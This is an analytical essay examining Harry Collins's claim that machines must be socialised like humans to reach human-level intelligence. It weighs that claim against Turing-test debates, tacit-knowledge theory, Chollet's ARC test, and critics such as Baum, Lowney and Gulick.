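# Whether a machine must be socialised like a human to match the best human performance

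## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Socialisation is the learning of a group's language, skills, norms and unspoken understandings by taking part in its life. Some scholars hold that a machine would have to be socialised, as every competent adult has been, before it could match human intelligence. The chief proponent is Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science who spent some 45 years among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. *Artifictional intelligence* (Collins, 2018) makes two claims. The first, as quoted on the website Conversational Leadership, is that a computer would have to be "fully embedded in normal human society" before it could speak a natural language fluently, pass a severe Turing test (a test of whether judges can tell it from a person in conversation) and have full human-like intelligence. The second is that "incremental progress based on current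 techniques" will not embed any computer in society that fully. Collins holds that human intelligence is a property of societies, whereas most AI researchers look for it in the brain. Others reply that human intelligence is only one example of intelligence, and that a machine may equal or beat the best people at a task by a different route.

The current techniques in 2018 were deep learning, in which layered networks of artificial neurons find patterns in very large collections of data. Collins told Justin Richards, in a conversation about the book, that going further would take a breakthrough, and that he expected none until people understood that they had to make social machines. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, have since conceded that neural networks come much closer to being embedded in society than earlier kinds of AI did, though they still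 find the embedding incomplete. They keep the general argument. *More problems of large language models* (June 2026), which builds on their work, traces thirteen kinds of failure in language models to one main cause, the sources of the models' information.

Full embedding would involve the three stages of human socialisation that Collins (2024) describes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. In primary socialisation, at home, a child learns its native spoken language and its first moral concepts. Secondary socialisation, at school, adds written language and early technical ideas. Tertiary socialisation, in higher education or an apprenticeship, adds the language and skills of a specialism. A child therefore talks and has some notion of truth and lying well before it reads.

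Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, reviewed Collins's 2018 book in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020). According to Baum, the book's central argument is that a machine must actively participate in society as well as observe it and process data about it. It is less clear whether participation requires a human-like body. Collins considers the possibility that a robot might have to do something like share meals, but also notes that people born with severe physical disabilities become fully fluent.

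### The Turing test, ordinary and severe

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing sought to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a less vague one. He began with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the form that researchers use today, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine at the same time, and both try to persuade the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent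 chance of being right after five minutes.

Collins's severe test requires more than five minutes of chat. As Baum explains it, highly skilled judges can ask about almost anything over an extended period. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) wants the judges to look above all for "repair", the everyday skill of working out from context what a mumbling or careless speaker meant. He commits himself to saying that someone has simulated human intelligence if a machine passes such a test honestly, whatever mechanism it uses.

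Philosophers also disagree about whether passing any such test would prove that a machine has a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* cites Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imagined entity that uses words just as people do but has no intelligence. That dispute need not be settled here. For the question of socialisation, "human-like intelligence" means the ability to take a person's place in conversation and social life without anyone noticing the difference. Jones and Bergen call this substitutability, and an observer can check it without a theory of what a mind is.

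### What it takes to be a precondition

Collins's first proposition makes socialisation a precondition, which logicians call a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that I can open without force only by using my key. Using the key is necessary, so if I opened the door without force, I used the key. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. Collins does not claim that socialisation is sufficient, and it isn't, since a family dog spends its whole life in human society and never learns to talk.

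Everyone who has played first-rate chess grew up among other people. A million more such players would confirm that socialisation is the usual way to become good at chess and leave open whether there is another way. But one clear case of first-rate chess without socialisation would refute the claim that socialisation is necessary. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises his view that experience can never verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it.

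The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, because grandmasters take in the board as a whole and computers could only calculate move by move. According to Collins, who thinks well of Dreyfus, computers needed only to calculate a little further ahead and estimate the strength of a position to beat anyone. Dreyfus may have described human players correctly, but he was wrong to assume that a machine had to play as they do.

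In the key example, the key is necessary only because of the words "without violence". Without that condition, a crowbar would also work. The word "human-like" can have the same effect in the argument about machines. If it restricts how a machine may reach a result, socialisation may seem necessary only because the wording excludes every other route.

Popper accepted that in practice people can dispute a counter-instance. If an apparently unsocialised machine passed a severe test, a defender of Collins could deny that it really passed or that it was really unsocialised. The second reply risks making the proposition true by definition. Collins in 2021 described a properly designed Turing test as one that looks for a computer's ability to embed itself in society, and if passing is itself the proof of embedding, no machine could ever pass without being embedded. Popper's remedy was to agree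 beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. Here, that means judging how much contact a machine has had with society from how it learned, before anyone looks at how well it performs.

Collins joins three achievements with an "and", so a machine that is fluent but fails the severe test does not refute his first proposition. Together, his two propositions rule out human-like intelligence for any machine built by step-by-step improvement of 2018 methods. If such a machine did have it, at least one proposition would be false, but that alone would not show which. The machine might have managed without society, or it might have entered society in a way Collins thought impossible.

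### Three things a machine might be asked to achieve

People who say that a machine "needs to be socialised" may have any of three goals in mind. In the narrowest version of the claim, which is the one Collins wrote down, the goal is human-like intelligence. In the second, it is to match the best human performance on social tasks, such as negotiating, teaching or consoling, where success depends on how other people respond. In the strongest, it is to match the best human performance on every task. This version is false if an unsocialised machine does even one task as well as the best person.

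Being human-like and performing well are separate achievements, and they sometimes conflict, as Turing recognised. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. A calculator would do better at the task, but its answer would show that it was a machine. Turing also raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied only that it doesn't matter if the machine is good enough to win the game. Jones and Bergen point out a similar conflict for modern language models, which have to feign ignorance of things most people don't know.

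Collins does not defend the boldest version. He told Richards that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, won by brute force, which was impressive but not human-like intelligence. Collins and Thorne also see no reason why machines that win games with fixed rules should not contribute to what they call hypernormal science, a field with such settled methods that progress consists of solving many set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They are much more doubtful about sciences closely tied to policy, such as the study of Covid lockdowns, because judgements there vary with moral codes and social context. So Collins holds the narrow version outright and leans towards the one about social tasks. Evidence that machines excel at fixed-rule problems refutes the boldest version but not his position.

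### How machines learn, and how much of society reaches them

How much a machine takes in from society depends on its training. Self-play is at one extreme. A program starts with the rules of a game, plays against itself, badly at first, and adjusts after each round to make the moves that led to victory more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. Collins reckons that such a machine needs a day or two and millions of games to learn to beat anyone at chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess and Go this way.

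Developers train a large language model on human writing. They give a neural network a stretch of text and have it predict the next word or part of a word. They then compare the prediction with what the writer wrote, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the right prediction more likely next time. The procedure repeats this over an enormous stock of books, articles and web pages. Collins compares the result to the predictive text on a phone. When he typed "what is the highest mountain in t", his word processor suggested "he world", because people nearly always finish the sentence that way. A language model continues like this for paragraphs, though it does not always choose the most likely word, because that makes for dull prose.

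A network trained only this far will continue any text, sensible or vile, so developers add a stage of human feedback. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first prepared examples of good answers, then had people rank alternative answers to the same question. From those rankings it built a reward model, a program that scores new answers roughly as the people would have done, and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Collins calls such correction after the fact retrospective socialisation. In mathematics or programming, software can check an answer and supply the reward, so no person has to judge it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from refining models after the initial training on data.

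These methods involve three degrees of contact with society. Here, a machine has no contact if it learns nothing from what people do or write. Its makers still choose the game and define winning, so even AlphaZero could be said to carry a trace of society, but only in the problem it was set. A machine may instead learn from society's written records, as a language model does in its first stage of training. Or it may take part in society, dealing over time with people who answer it, correct it and expect something of it. Human feedback falls between learning from records and taking part, because people respond to the machine, but only to grade it.

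Collins and Thorne describe a case from laser physics that shows why the difference between reading and taking part can matter. In the early days of a type of gas laser, scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one connecting lead short enough for the laser to work, though a builder could copy the habit without knowing the reason. The explanation was later published, and readers could then learn what had once required contact with a successful group. The amount of contact a task requires can therefore fall over time.

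A chess program that has had no social contact beats every human player, which refutes the boldest version of the claim. It does not refute the narrow version, which concerns tasks such as comforting a friend. Collins remarks that a human-like opponent in April 2020 would have made small talk about the coronavirus before playing, and AlphaZero could not. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) presents the hypothesis that human brains evolved for social life and that reasoning and problem-solving are by-products. Even if that is how people became able to play chess, a machine may acquire the ability differently, so the hypothesis does not support the boldest version.

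Comforting someone has no fixed rules or agreed winning position, so a machine can't learn it through self-play. A model trained on written records has learned from many letters of condolence and may well find better words than most people would. That could be enough to equal the best human performance in a typed message to a stranger. Comforting a friend who has just lost a brother is harder, because the best comforter may be someone who knew the brother and can tell from long acquaintance when to stop talking, and little of that knowledge is in any text. If the friend must also never suspect a machine, the standard has changed from doing the task well to being human-like. If the friend will accept comfort only from someone who shared the loss, sharing it is part of the task, and every outsider, human or machine, fails by definition.

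## The sociological argument that intelligence has to be acquired in society

Collins argues that intelligence belongs to societies. Languages and specialist skills belong to groups, and individuals draw on what their groups know. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words. For example, no manual teaches when to stop talking to a grieving friend. The right moment varies from one community to another, and people learn it by growing up in one. Collins concludes that a newcomer can acquire tacit knowledge only by living in the group. The earlier steps of the argument are about people, but this last one covers any newcomer, including a machine, and the claim that a machine must be socialised depends on it.

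### How a group can know something

Language is the clearest example of group property. Anyone can coin a word, but its adoption depends on the group. As Collins (2008) writes in *The New Orthodoxy*, "Individuals propose but only the collectivity disposes." People with much the same bodies also come to see the world differently in different groups. Pets don't vary in this way, even though they live with people. Cats and dogs in vegetarian families, for example, don't become vegetarian. Collins calls the capacity behind this variation "socialness" and thinks it is as basic a feature of the world as consciousness is for the philosopher David Chalmers.

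In 2024 Collins compared the individual to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is dipped into. In the same way, the language a person speaks fluently and any more specialised understanding they have depend on the society around them. On this view, the brain mainly draws knowledge from the groups around it. A stone in the same liquid would give no reading, and Collins accepts that the learner also needs a suitable brain.

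Collins argues that the group's knowledge can't simply be written down, because each rule needs another rule for applying it. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he calls this the rules regress. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to know what to do about wine. One rule tells it to take a bottle to a dinner party, and another to buy a bottle at a restaurant. The computer then needs a rule for telling which of the two it is at, another for applying that rule, and so on without end. Collins had made a similar point about school algebra in a much earlier paper. A teacher can explain in a particular week that you get all the x's on one side, but no teacher sets aside a week to explain that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, or that it may stand for something else in the next problem. Anyone who tried to list all such conventions would end up listing every use of x so far,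 and the list still wouldn't show how to interpret the next one.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

That early paper was about lasers, and when Collins submitted it he had never heard of tacit knowledge. A referee told him that this was his subject, and that Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had already named it. Polanyi's famous example was riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. Decades later Collins decided that the term covered three different things, which he had mixed up in everything he had written. He set them out in a 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, and more briefly in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers.

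Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or an expert not realising what a newcomer needs to hear. With effort, people can put it into words, at least a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Cyclists can't balance by following instructions because a bicycle falls too fast. On an asteroid with very weak gravity, it would fall slowly enough for a rider to consult rules for balancing, much as people follow instructions to assemble flat-pack furniture. Engineers have built a machine that balances on a bicycle, using, as far as Collins knows, gyroscopes and a feedback system. Collins (2007), in *Bicycling on the Moon*, had already distinguished this kind of knowledge from the collective kind, arguing that the two have different causes and consequences.

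The cyclist needs collective tacit knowledge to ride in traffic. Riding in traffic differs between China and America, and the rider has to understand how people there behave and what they expect. Collins thinks this is the only one of the three kinds of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit, though he adds "as far as we can foresee" and allows that some genius may explain social life tomorrow.

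A single activity usually involves all three. In the master baker example from Collins's book, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still count as good. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, and only the group's standards make that the wrong move.

The best-documented case is still the TEA laser, a gas laser described in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). Its builders did well to copy the upside-down capacitor of a group whose laser worked, whether or not they knew the reason for it. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins tracked down seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had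 tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or the transfer of staff. Even visits often ended in failure, because the people who owned a working laser did not know which of its features mattered. In one case they passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the machining impossibly hard. Another got its laser working with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

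Publications left out a great deal, partly by accident and partly on purpose. One physicist told Collins that he always told the truth and nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth. The study is strong evidence that skilled people know more than they publish. It is weaker evidence that a group can never pass some of its knowledge to outsiders. Collins has since said that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which people can eventually write down.

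The study also contains a counter-example to its own conclusion. The Canadians had no group with a working laser to copy. They built theirs by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. Collins accepted in 1974 that another laboratory might re-invent the laser without looking at the literature at all, and a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with one version of it. All these people were trained physicists, so they had plenty of general socialisation, but contact with people who already had the skill was only one way of getting it.

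### Salutes, greetings and a man's height

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided human actions into two kinds to show what machines could take over. Actions they called mimeomorphic, such as saluting or keying in a telephone number, consist of the same movements every time. An observer who understood nothing about the society could copy them, as birdwatchers copy bird calls. Actions they called polimorphic need different movements on different occasions. Someone who greeted a colleague the same way every morning would soon seem to be joking, or unwell. Collins can greet his beloved after a long absence with "you bastard" and trust her to hear a declaration of love, but he couldn't say it to a stranger. The same movement can also serve for different actions, as when a signature pays a bill, ends a love letter or surrenders a country.

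Giving the right greeting requires understanding the social setting. Collins therefore saw no reason in principle why machines could not perform every mimeomorphic action, but he could not foresee a way for them to perform polimorphic ones.

Collins argues that even arithmetic has a polimorphic part. He is 69 inches tall, and an inch is 2.54 centimetres. A calculator multiplies the two and returns 175.26. His height matches that figure for a fraction of a second at most, since it changes with his breathing and the state of his hair. He reads the display, thinks "175" and doesn't notice that he has corrected anything. Collins concludes that the calculator is in this sense worse at arithmetic than he is, because doing arithmetic well includes choosing the precision that suits the occasion.

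Whether Collins is right depends on how one states the task. If it is to multiply 69 by 2.54, the calculator did it perfectly and faster than he could, but if it is to tell a tailor how tall he is, Collins did the last step himself by rounding the result. A programmer could add a rule that rounds heights to the nearest centimetre. Collins would reply that the machine must then know when a number is a height and when a millimetre matters, which brings back the rules regress. The example is a good warning against crediting a machine with work that its user does. But it leaves open how a machine might learn when to round, and a large set of examples in which people mention their heights looks like a reasonable place to start.

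### Groups within groups

Collins compares society to a cauliflower, which is made up of florets that are themselves made up of smaller florets. Society likewise consists of groups within groups, and wouldn't exist without them. At the top level, nearly everyone shares such things as a native language, a moral code and a sense of what counts as dirty. Lower levels include scientists, then physicists, then the few hundred or so physicists who work on a particular problem. Collins calls this the fractal model, because people join a group in the same way at every level. Brown-haired people aren't a group in this sense, because having brown hair involves no tacit understanding. Someone can easily pass as brown-haired by lying, but would find it much harder to pass as a physicist when questioned by one. On this picture, a person is made up of the groups that he or she has joined.

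The three stages of socialisation, from the family through school to a profession, take a child from the top of this structure down into its specialised parts. Collins argues that the process has to begin in a small, closed circle because a child needs to hear the same object given the same name every time. If parents called the rattle a rattle on Monday, a dummy on Tuesday and a dog on Wednesday, the child would never learn to name anything or discover that the world is stable. He suggests that consistent naming is also how children first learn what truth is. Like families, research scientists work in small groups whose members trust one another and talk face to face. They shut out most of what outsiders propose, because otherwise they could never settle what they were looking at.

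It follows, as Collins says, that better socialisation is narrower, which conflicts with the common assumption in AI that more data is better. His evidence for the comparison is much stronger for physicists, whom he spent decades watching, than for infants, about whom he openly says he is speculating.

### Six levels of artificial intelligence

Collins turned the theory into a scale for AI in 2018 and explained it again in 2021. He uses "prosthesis" to mean anything that takes over a job in society that a person once did.

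| Level | Collins's name for it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | The controls of washing machines and power stations |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Calculators and voice assistants, whose mistakes people put right without noticing |
| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that make sense of people's broken speech as well as people make sense of theirs |
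| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | Machines that do the same by broadly the same mechanism as people |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop a human-like culture of their own |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Groups of machines so foreign that no judge would know what to ask them |

There is no sharp boundary between levels I and II, but Collins sees a huge gap between levels II and III. In 2021 he placed the best AI at the upper edge of level II, where people repair the machine's mistakes but it doesn't repair theirs, as with the calculator. A machine at level III would have to use context as well as a person does, and so could pass a severe Turing test.

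Collins gives the example of a machine that has to put into French a sentence about a trophy that would not fit a suitcase "because it was too small". The French pronoun for "it" must match the gender of its noun, so the translator has to know whether the trophy or the suitcase was too small, which requires knowing what people do with suitcases. By the time Collins's article appeared, machines were already solving about 90 per cent of puzzles of this type. Since people get nearly all of them right, Collins thought the machines were relying on ad hoc engineering, and that there would always be new puzzles. On this view, no particular success would show that machines had closed the gap with people, but it is also hard to say in advance how many successes would.

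Level III leaves the mechanism open, as Collins's severe test does, and does not even require consciousness. Collins thus concedes a good deal to those who think there are other routes to intelligence, but he still requires the machine to get into society somehow.

### Whether the learner needs a body

Hubert Dreyfus gave a different reason for doubting that computers could be intelligent. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he argued that people cope with the world through their bodies, without consulting a model of it. A skilled carpenter does not think about the hammer, and a cyclist who starts thinking about balance may fall off. According to *The Rise of the Machine*, a paper on tacit knowledge and neural networks by the philosopher Charles Lowney (2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, because nobody could set out the skill as the explicit instructions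 that computers require.

Collins thinks Dreyfus described people correctly but drew the wrong lesson for machines. Cyclists do best when they aren't paying attention, but this is a fact about human beings, and it made no difference to the engineers who built the bicycle-riding machine. In Collins's view, Dreyfus overlooked society, so his examples fit a rabbit eating a carrot as well as a person using a hammer.

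Collins agrees that the human body has shaped human language. A species without hands, for example, would hardly have a word for a tennis racket. But he denies that each speaker needs a typical body. He draws an analogy with a rabbit that loses two legs, which will soon die but can still father a perfectly formed rabbit first. Similarly, he argues, a person born with severe disabilities can speak a language that bears no trace of them, as long as they have a brain, hearing and a voice, or something equivalent, and live among people who talk. He calls this the minimal embodiment thesis.

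The idea behind it is interactional expertise, fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that someone with complete fluency and no practical ability would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any purely verbal test. As evidence, Collins cites imitation games, including some in which he posed as a physicist, and a disabled woman called Madeleine, whose command of language the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger have disputed what these cases prove. If the hypothesis holds, a machine needs social contact more than it needs a body. Collins treats the body as necessary only at level V. He says a society of talking dogs could borrow the human word for a tennis racket but could not keep it in use without humans.

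In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland extended Dreyfus's argument to deep learning. By Fjelland's account, Dreyfus objected that computers have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. Fjelland argued that learning from huge collections of data has brought impressive results on particular tasks, but that computers are still not in the world, so general intelligence is out of their reach in principle. Collins could accept the part about childhood and cultural practice but would reject the part about the body, and he usually says "not foreseeable" where Fjelland says "impossible". Fjelland's stronger claim requires a reason why nothing else could produce general intelligence, as well as a description of how humans acquire it.

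In a survey that Baum and two colleagues published in 2011, most experts on artificial general intelligence thought that such a system could work with only a minimal text or voice connection and would not need a real or virtual robot body. Baum suspects that they were right and that fairly limited interaction with people may be enough, but he says the question is hard to settle. The experts were giving their expectations about a kind of system they had not yet built.

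### How Collins revised the case

When Collins published *Artificial Experts* in 1990, the leading AI programs consisted of rules. Programmers interviewed an expert, such as a doctor or an engineer, and tried to turn the expert's knowledge into words and then code. Collins's theory explained why these programs were brittle. The interviews missed whatever the experts could not put into words, the rules gave no guidance on when to break them, and they went out of date as society changed. In 1998 he made the more general point that programmers were replacing socialness, the ability to join a society, with mechanical rule-following.

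In 2008 Collins wrote that no currently foreseeable machine could mimic the way people ride in traffic. Lowney points out that cars now drive themselves through traffic. He recalls Collins arguing that this would never happen, which is a stronger claim than the one Collins made in 2008. Lowney does not think Dreyfus or Collins was entirely wrong, because both identified real and important skills. He says their mistake was to defend what is special about people by pointing to things machines could not yet do, so they had to retreat each time a machine did one. The cars do count against Collins's forecast, and they show that a machine can manage at least part of a collective practice without having been socialised as a child.

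Deep learning changed the argument because these systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Collins welcomed this. When programs trained on the internet produced racist and sexist language, he found the result sad but called it a triumph for the technique, because it showed that the programs could absorb a society. His 2018 book includes a test of Google Translate on a cricketing phrase, "I field at short leg". The phrase came back intact after translation into Hindi or Afrikaans, which are spoken in places where people play cricket, but it came back from French as "I plant with short leg". The program's output depended on the society whose language it had sampled.

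By then he complained that the sample was incomplete. He disagreed with the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who proposed that programmers fill the gaps by hand. He argued that a lot of built-in Western common sense would make it harder for a machine to learn how people in any other society see the world. He thought the machine should start with little more than the ability to recognise basic shapes and patterns, and learn the rest from the people around it, as a child does.

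The complaint changed again with language models. In 2024 Collins wrote that such a model's education starts with written text, most of the way through secondary socialisation, and skips the stage at which children learn about truth. He suggested bringing a machine up in a family, which would require it to understand speech and recognise objects. He thought these abilities were no longer beyond the reach of future technology. In 2026 Collins and Thorne emphasised the spoken discussion inside small groups of experts, where new science begins and to which the models have no access. They could already imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins had done, though it would still lack a physicist's general training.

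Critics of this kind are often accused of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. Collins answers that AI researchers should be the first to say what their machines can't do. He also defends the word "never", arguing that outsiders should act as an opposing team and tell the builders that they will never manage one thing without first doing another, because everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong. That is a sensible way to run a debate, and it means his "never" is best read as a challenge. His diagnosis of rule-based programs has held up well, but each revision of the argument has also allowed for machines taking in more of society than the previous version did, and by less human means.

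### Where Collins lets machines in

Collins's largest concession is that game-winning machines could contribute to hypernormal science, where the puzzles are already set. He and Thorne say that in most research, scientists argue about methods, judge whom to trust and gradually form a consensus. In a hypernormal field, students have absorbed the whole consensus by the time they finish a doctorate. After that, only time and resources limit their work, and they do not need to be especially creative or win over doubters.

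This seems to conflict with the rest of the theory, since hypernormal science depends on tacit knowledge like every other human activity. Collins and Thorne reply in a footnote that people sometimes deliberately imitate an unsocialised mechanism, as a soldier does when saluting. Much hypernormal work is of this type, and a machine can take it over because people already do it in a machine-like way.

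If that is right, a field may need socialised people to set it up but not to make its next discoveries. Collins would add that the machine depends on what those people did. That is true, but the machine may still do the task better than people do. He and Thorne insist that only some sciences end up hypernormal, "though perhaps an increasingly large subset". Sociology cannot settle in advance how large that subset will become.

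### From "this way" to "only this way"

One of Baum's concerns about the 2018 book is that Collins gives language too much weight. Collins treats language as the supreme human achievement because it makes culture possible and so separates people from animals. Baum replies that what separates people from animals matters less when the subject is machines. Other writers put ethics first, or common sense, which includes physical skills. Baum admits that he is no expert on which abilities matter most. Still, his objection has force against extending Collins's argument to every task, though much less against the narrow version, in which the goal is to take a person's place in conversation.

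In *Computer says*, a review of the same book for *The Psychologist*, Timms (2018) agreed that human-like AI was a long way off but complained that Collins had tried to explain everything with sociology alone. The book leaves out how intelligence evolved, how learning works and what motivates a creature to learn, and "intelligence" isn't in the index. These omissions matter because a theory of where knowledge is kept explains little about what different learners can do with it. To show that a neural network could not learn from a million conversations what a child learns from a family, Collins would need to explain how each of them learns.

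In *Machine and person*, Gulick (2023) prefers Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge to Collins's and attacks the sharp line that Collins draws between people and animals. Collins treats what animals know as strictly deterministic. Gulick argues that human language grows out of the bodily intelligence that people share with other animals, which would make society only part of the explanation. If he is right, a machine without a body would be less human-like than Collins thinks. But Gulick also holds that, now that machines learn for themselves, the test is whether they accomplish the same goals as people, by whatever means, and he notes that Collins concedes this. He remains doubtful about machines because people have to balance many goals at once and deal with failure, and an AI that could handle all the needs of a human life "resists development". This doubt is about how hard such an AI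 is to engineer and does not follow from any claim about upbringing.

The link between tacit knowledge and group life can also be questioned. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, asks why collective knowledge should have to stay tacit. If people can detect the cues that make a remark funny in one setting and rude in another, somebody could in principle identify those cues, write them down and program them into a machine. Collins answers that the knowledge is located in the collective rather than in any individual. Taber finds this a bold claim that needs more support.

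Neural networks have since made the dispute less pressing, because they can pick up cues that nobody has written down. Lowney emphasises this ability, noting that a network adjusts its connections until its answers are right, and that the programmers often can't say what the layers in between are doing. He compares this with a martial artist who finally gets hip power into a punch after months of trying. Collins tends to assume that if a machine can do something, people have made the knowledge behind it explicit. Lowney thinks instead that the knowledge may stay tacit inside the machine. If so, Collins's argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. If nobody can turn a group's knowledge into rules, a machine can't get that knowledge from rules, but it might still learn it from examples without living in the group.

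Collins argued in 2024 that because people in general acquire knowledge through socialisation, any machine able to take a person's place in society must be open to socialisation too. This doesn't follow, because all the cases he has studied are human and show only how humans acquire knowledge. He was more careful in 2008, when he called embedding a machine in society "the only way we know" to give it a human grasp of social context. He ended by suggesting that researchers either understand socialisation better or find some other means of mimicking it. There could be no other means if socialisation were strictly necessary. His own comparison with a thermometer supports this point, since a glass thermometer has to touch the liquid but an infrared one can read the liquid's surface temperature from across the room.

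Collins could complete his argument by showing that some of what a group knows leaves no usable trace in anything its members write, record or make. The laser study does not show this, since physicists later published what the first builders had left out. Talk among experts is a better candidate, but people can record it, and Collins and Thorne expect machines to follow it.

He also argued in 2008 that a table of ready-made answers, however ingenious, will fail a Turing test in a changing world unless people keep updating it. Greetings, jokes and standards of decency do change, and a machine that stopped learning some years ago would be recognisable as a machine. This is a strong argument that a machine needs continuing contact with society, but a weaker argument that it must take part, because it might keep up just by following what people say and write.

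## Whether human intelligence defines intelligence or is one example of it

Collins judges machines by conversation because the AI that interests him, as he described it in 2021, is a science that tries to find out how human intelligence works by building machines that mimic what people do. A machine that behaved unlike a person would teach him little, and he is unsure whether building a wholly alien intelligence would belong to the project at all. An engineer who wants a machine to design a bridge or find a proof is not trying to explain human intelligence, so the two could agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

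### Why people serve as the standard

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so everyone would reject a definition of intelligence that excluded them. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the concept of intelligence itself comes from the human case. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a practical reason for the human standard. He thinks that general intelligence has no essential connection with people, but that researchers usually aim at the human level because it is a more concrete target. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) report his view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but they reject the human standard.

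If human intelligence is not the standard, the word "intelligence" may become too broad. Collins's side can reply to anyone satisfied with machines that think better than people in some respects that such machines have existed since the slide rule. Collins's own example is the pocket calculator. Some scholars accept the broad meaning. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026) treats AI as a relationship in which artefacts appear to do people's mental work. Its examples include the abacus and the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake others for work.

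The slide rule is a good counterexample to the view that excelling at one thing makes a machine intelligent. But a requirement of breadth would also exclude the slide rule, and a machine can have breadth without resembling people. A machine that did several hundred different jobs well, none of them in a human way, would have very little in common with a slide rule. The example also concerns only what to call such a device, since the slide rule was better at multiplication than most of its users.

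The AI researcher François Chollet gave a more technical argument for the human standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a machine by its skill at a task, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If one player masters an unfamiliar game in ten rounds and another reaches the same skill in ten million, the first is much more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

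Chollet also argued that no system learns every conceivable task efficiently. Even people are general learners only within a certain range of tasks, so a test designer has to choose a range. He chose the human one because he considered it the only range that researchers can currently assess meaningfully. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. To make the comparison with people fair, it assumes only knowledge that people have from birth or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted. It leaves out language and most of what people learn from their culture.

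Collins and Chollet both measure machines against people, but Collins tests for what people get from society, while Chollet tries to exclude it from his test. A machine could therefore match people on Chollet's test without being socialised. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to that test, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Astra had learned from human text, so its scores do not show what a machine could do without any contact with society.

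Collins also writes that before AI, studying skill meant studying humans, but that philosophers and psychologists must now study "knowledge" instead of "human knowledge", including what machines can and cannot do. His human standard therefore reflects his choice of subject and leaves room for other kinds of knowledge.

### Seagulls and aeroplanes

Turing said that a machine might think very differently from a person, which shows that he did not mean his test as a definition of thinking. He proposed the test in place of the question "Can machines think?" because answering that question from the ordinary meaning of its words would require an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. A man who can think would still fail to pass as a machine because, as Turing noted, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

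Turing also thought it a superficial similarity that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, though some people considered it important. Charles Babbage had planned a purely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and Turing argued that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He concluded that anyone who wanted a better similarity should look at function.

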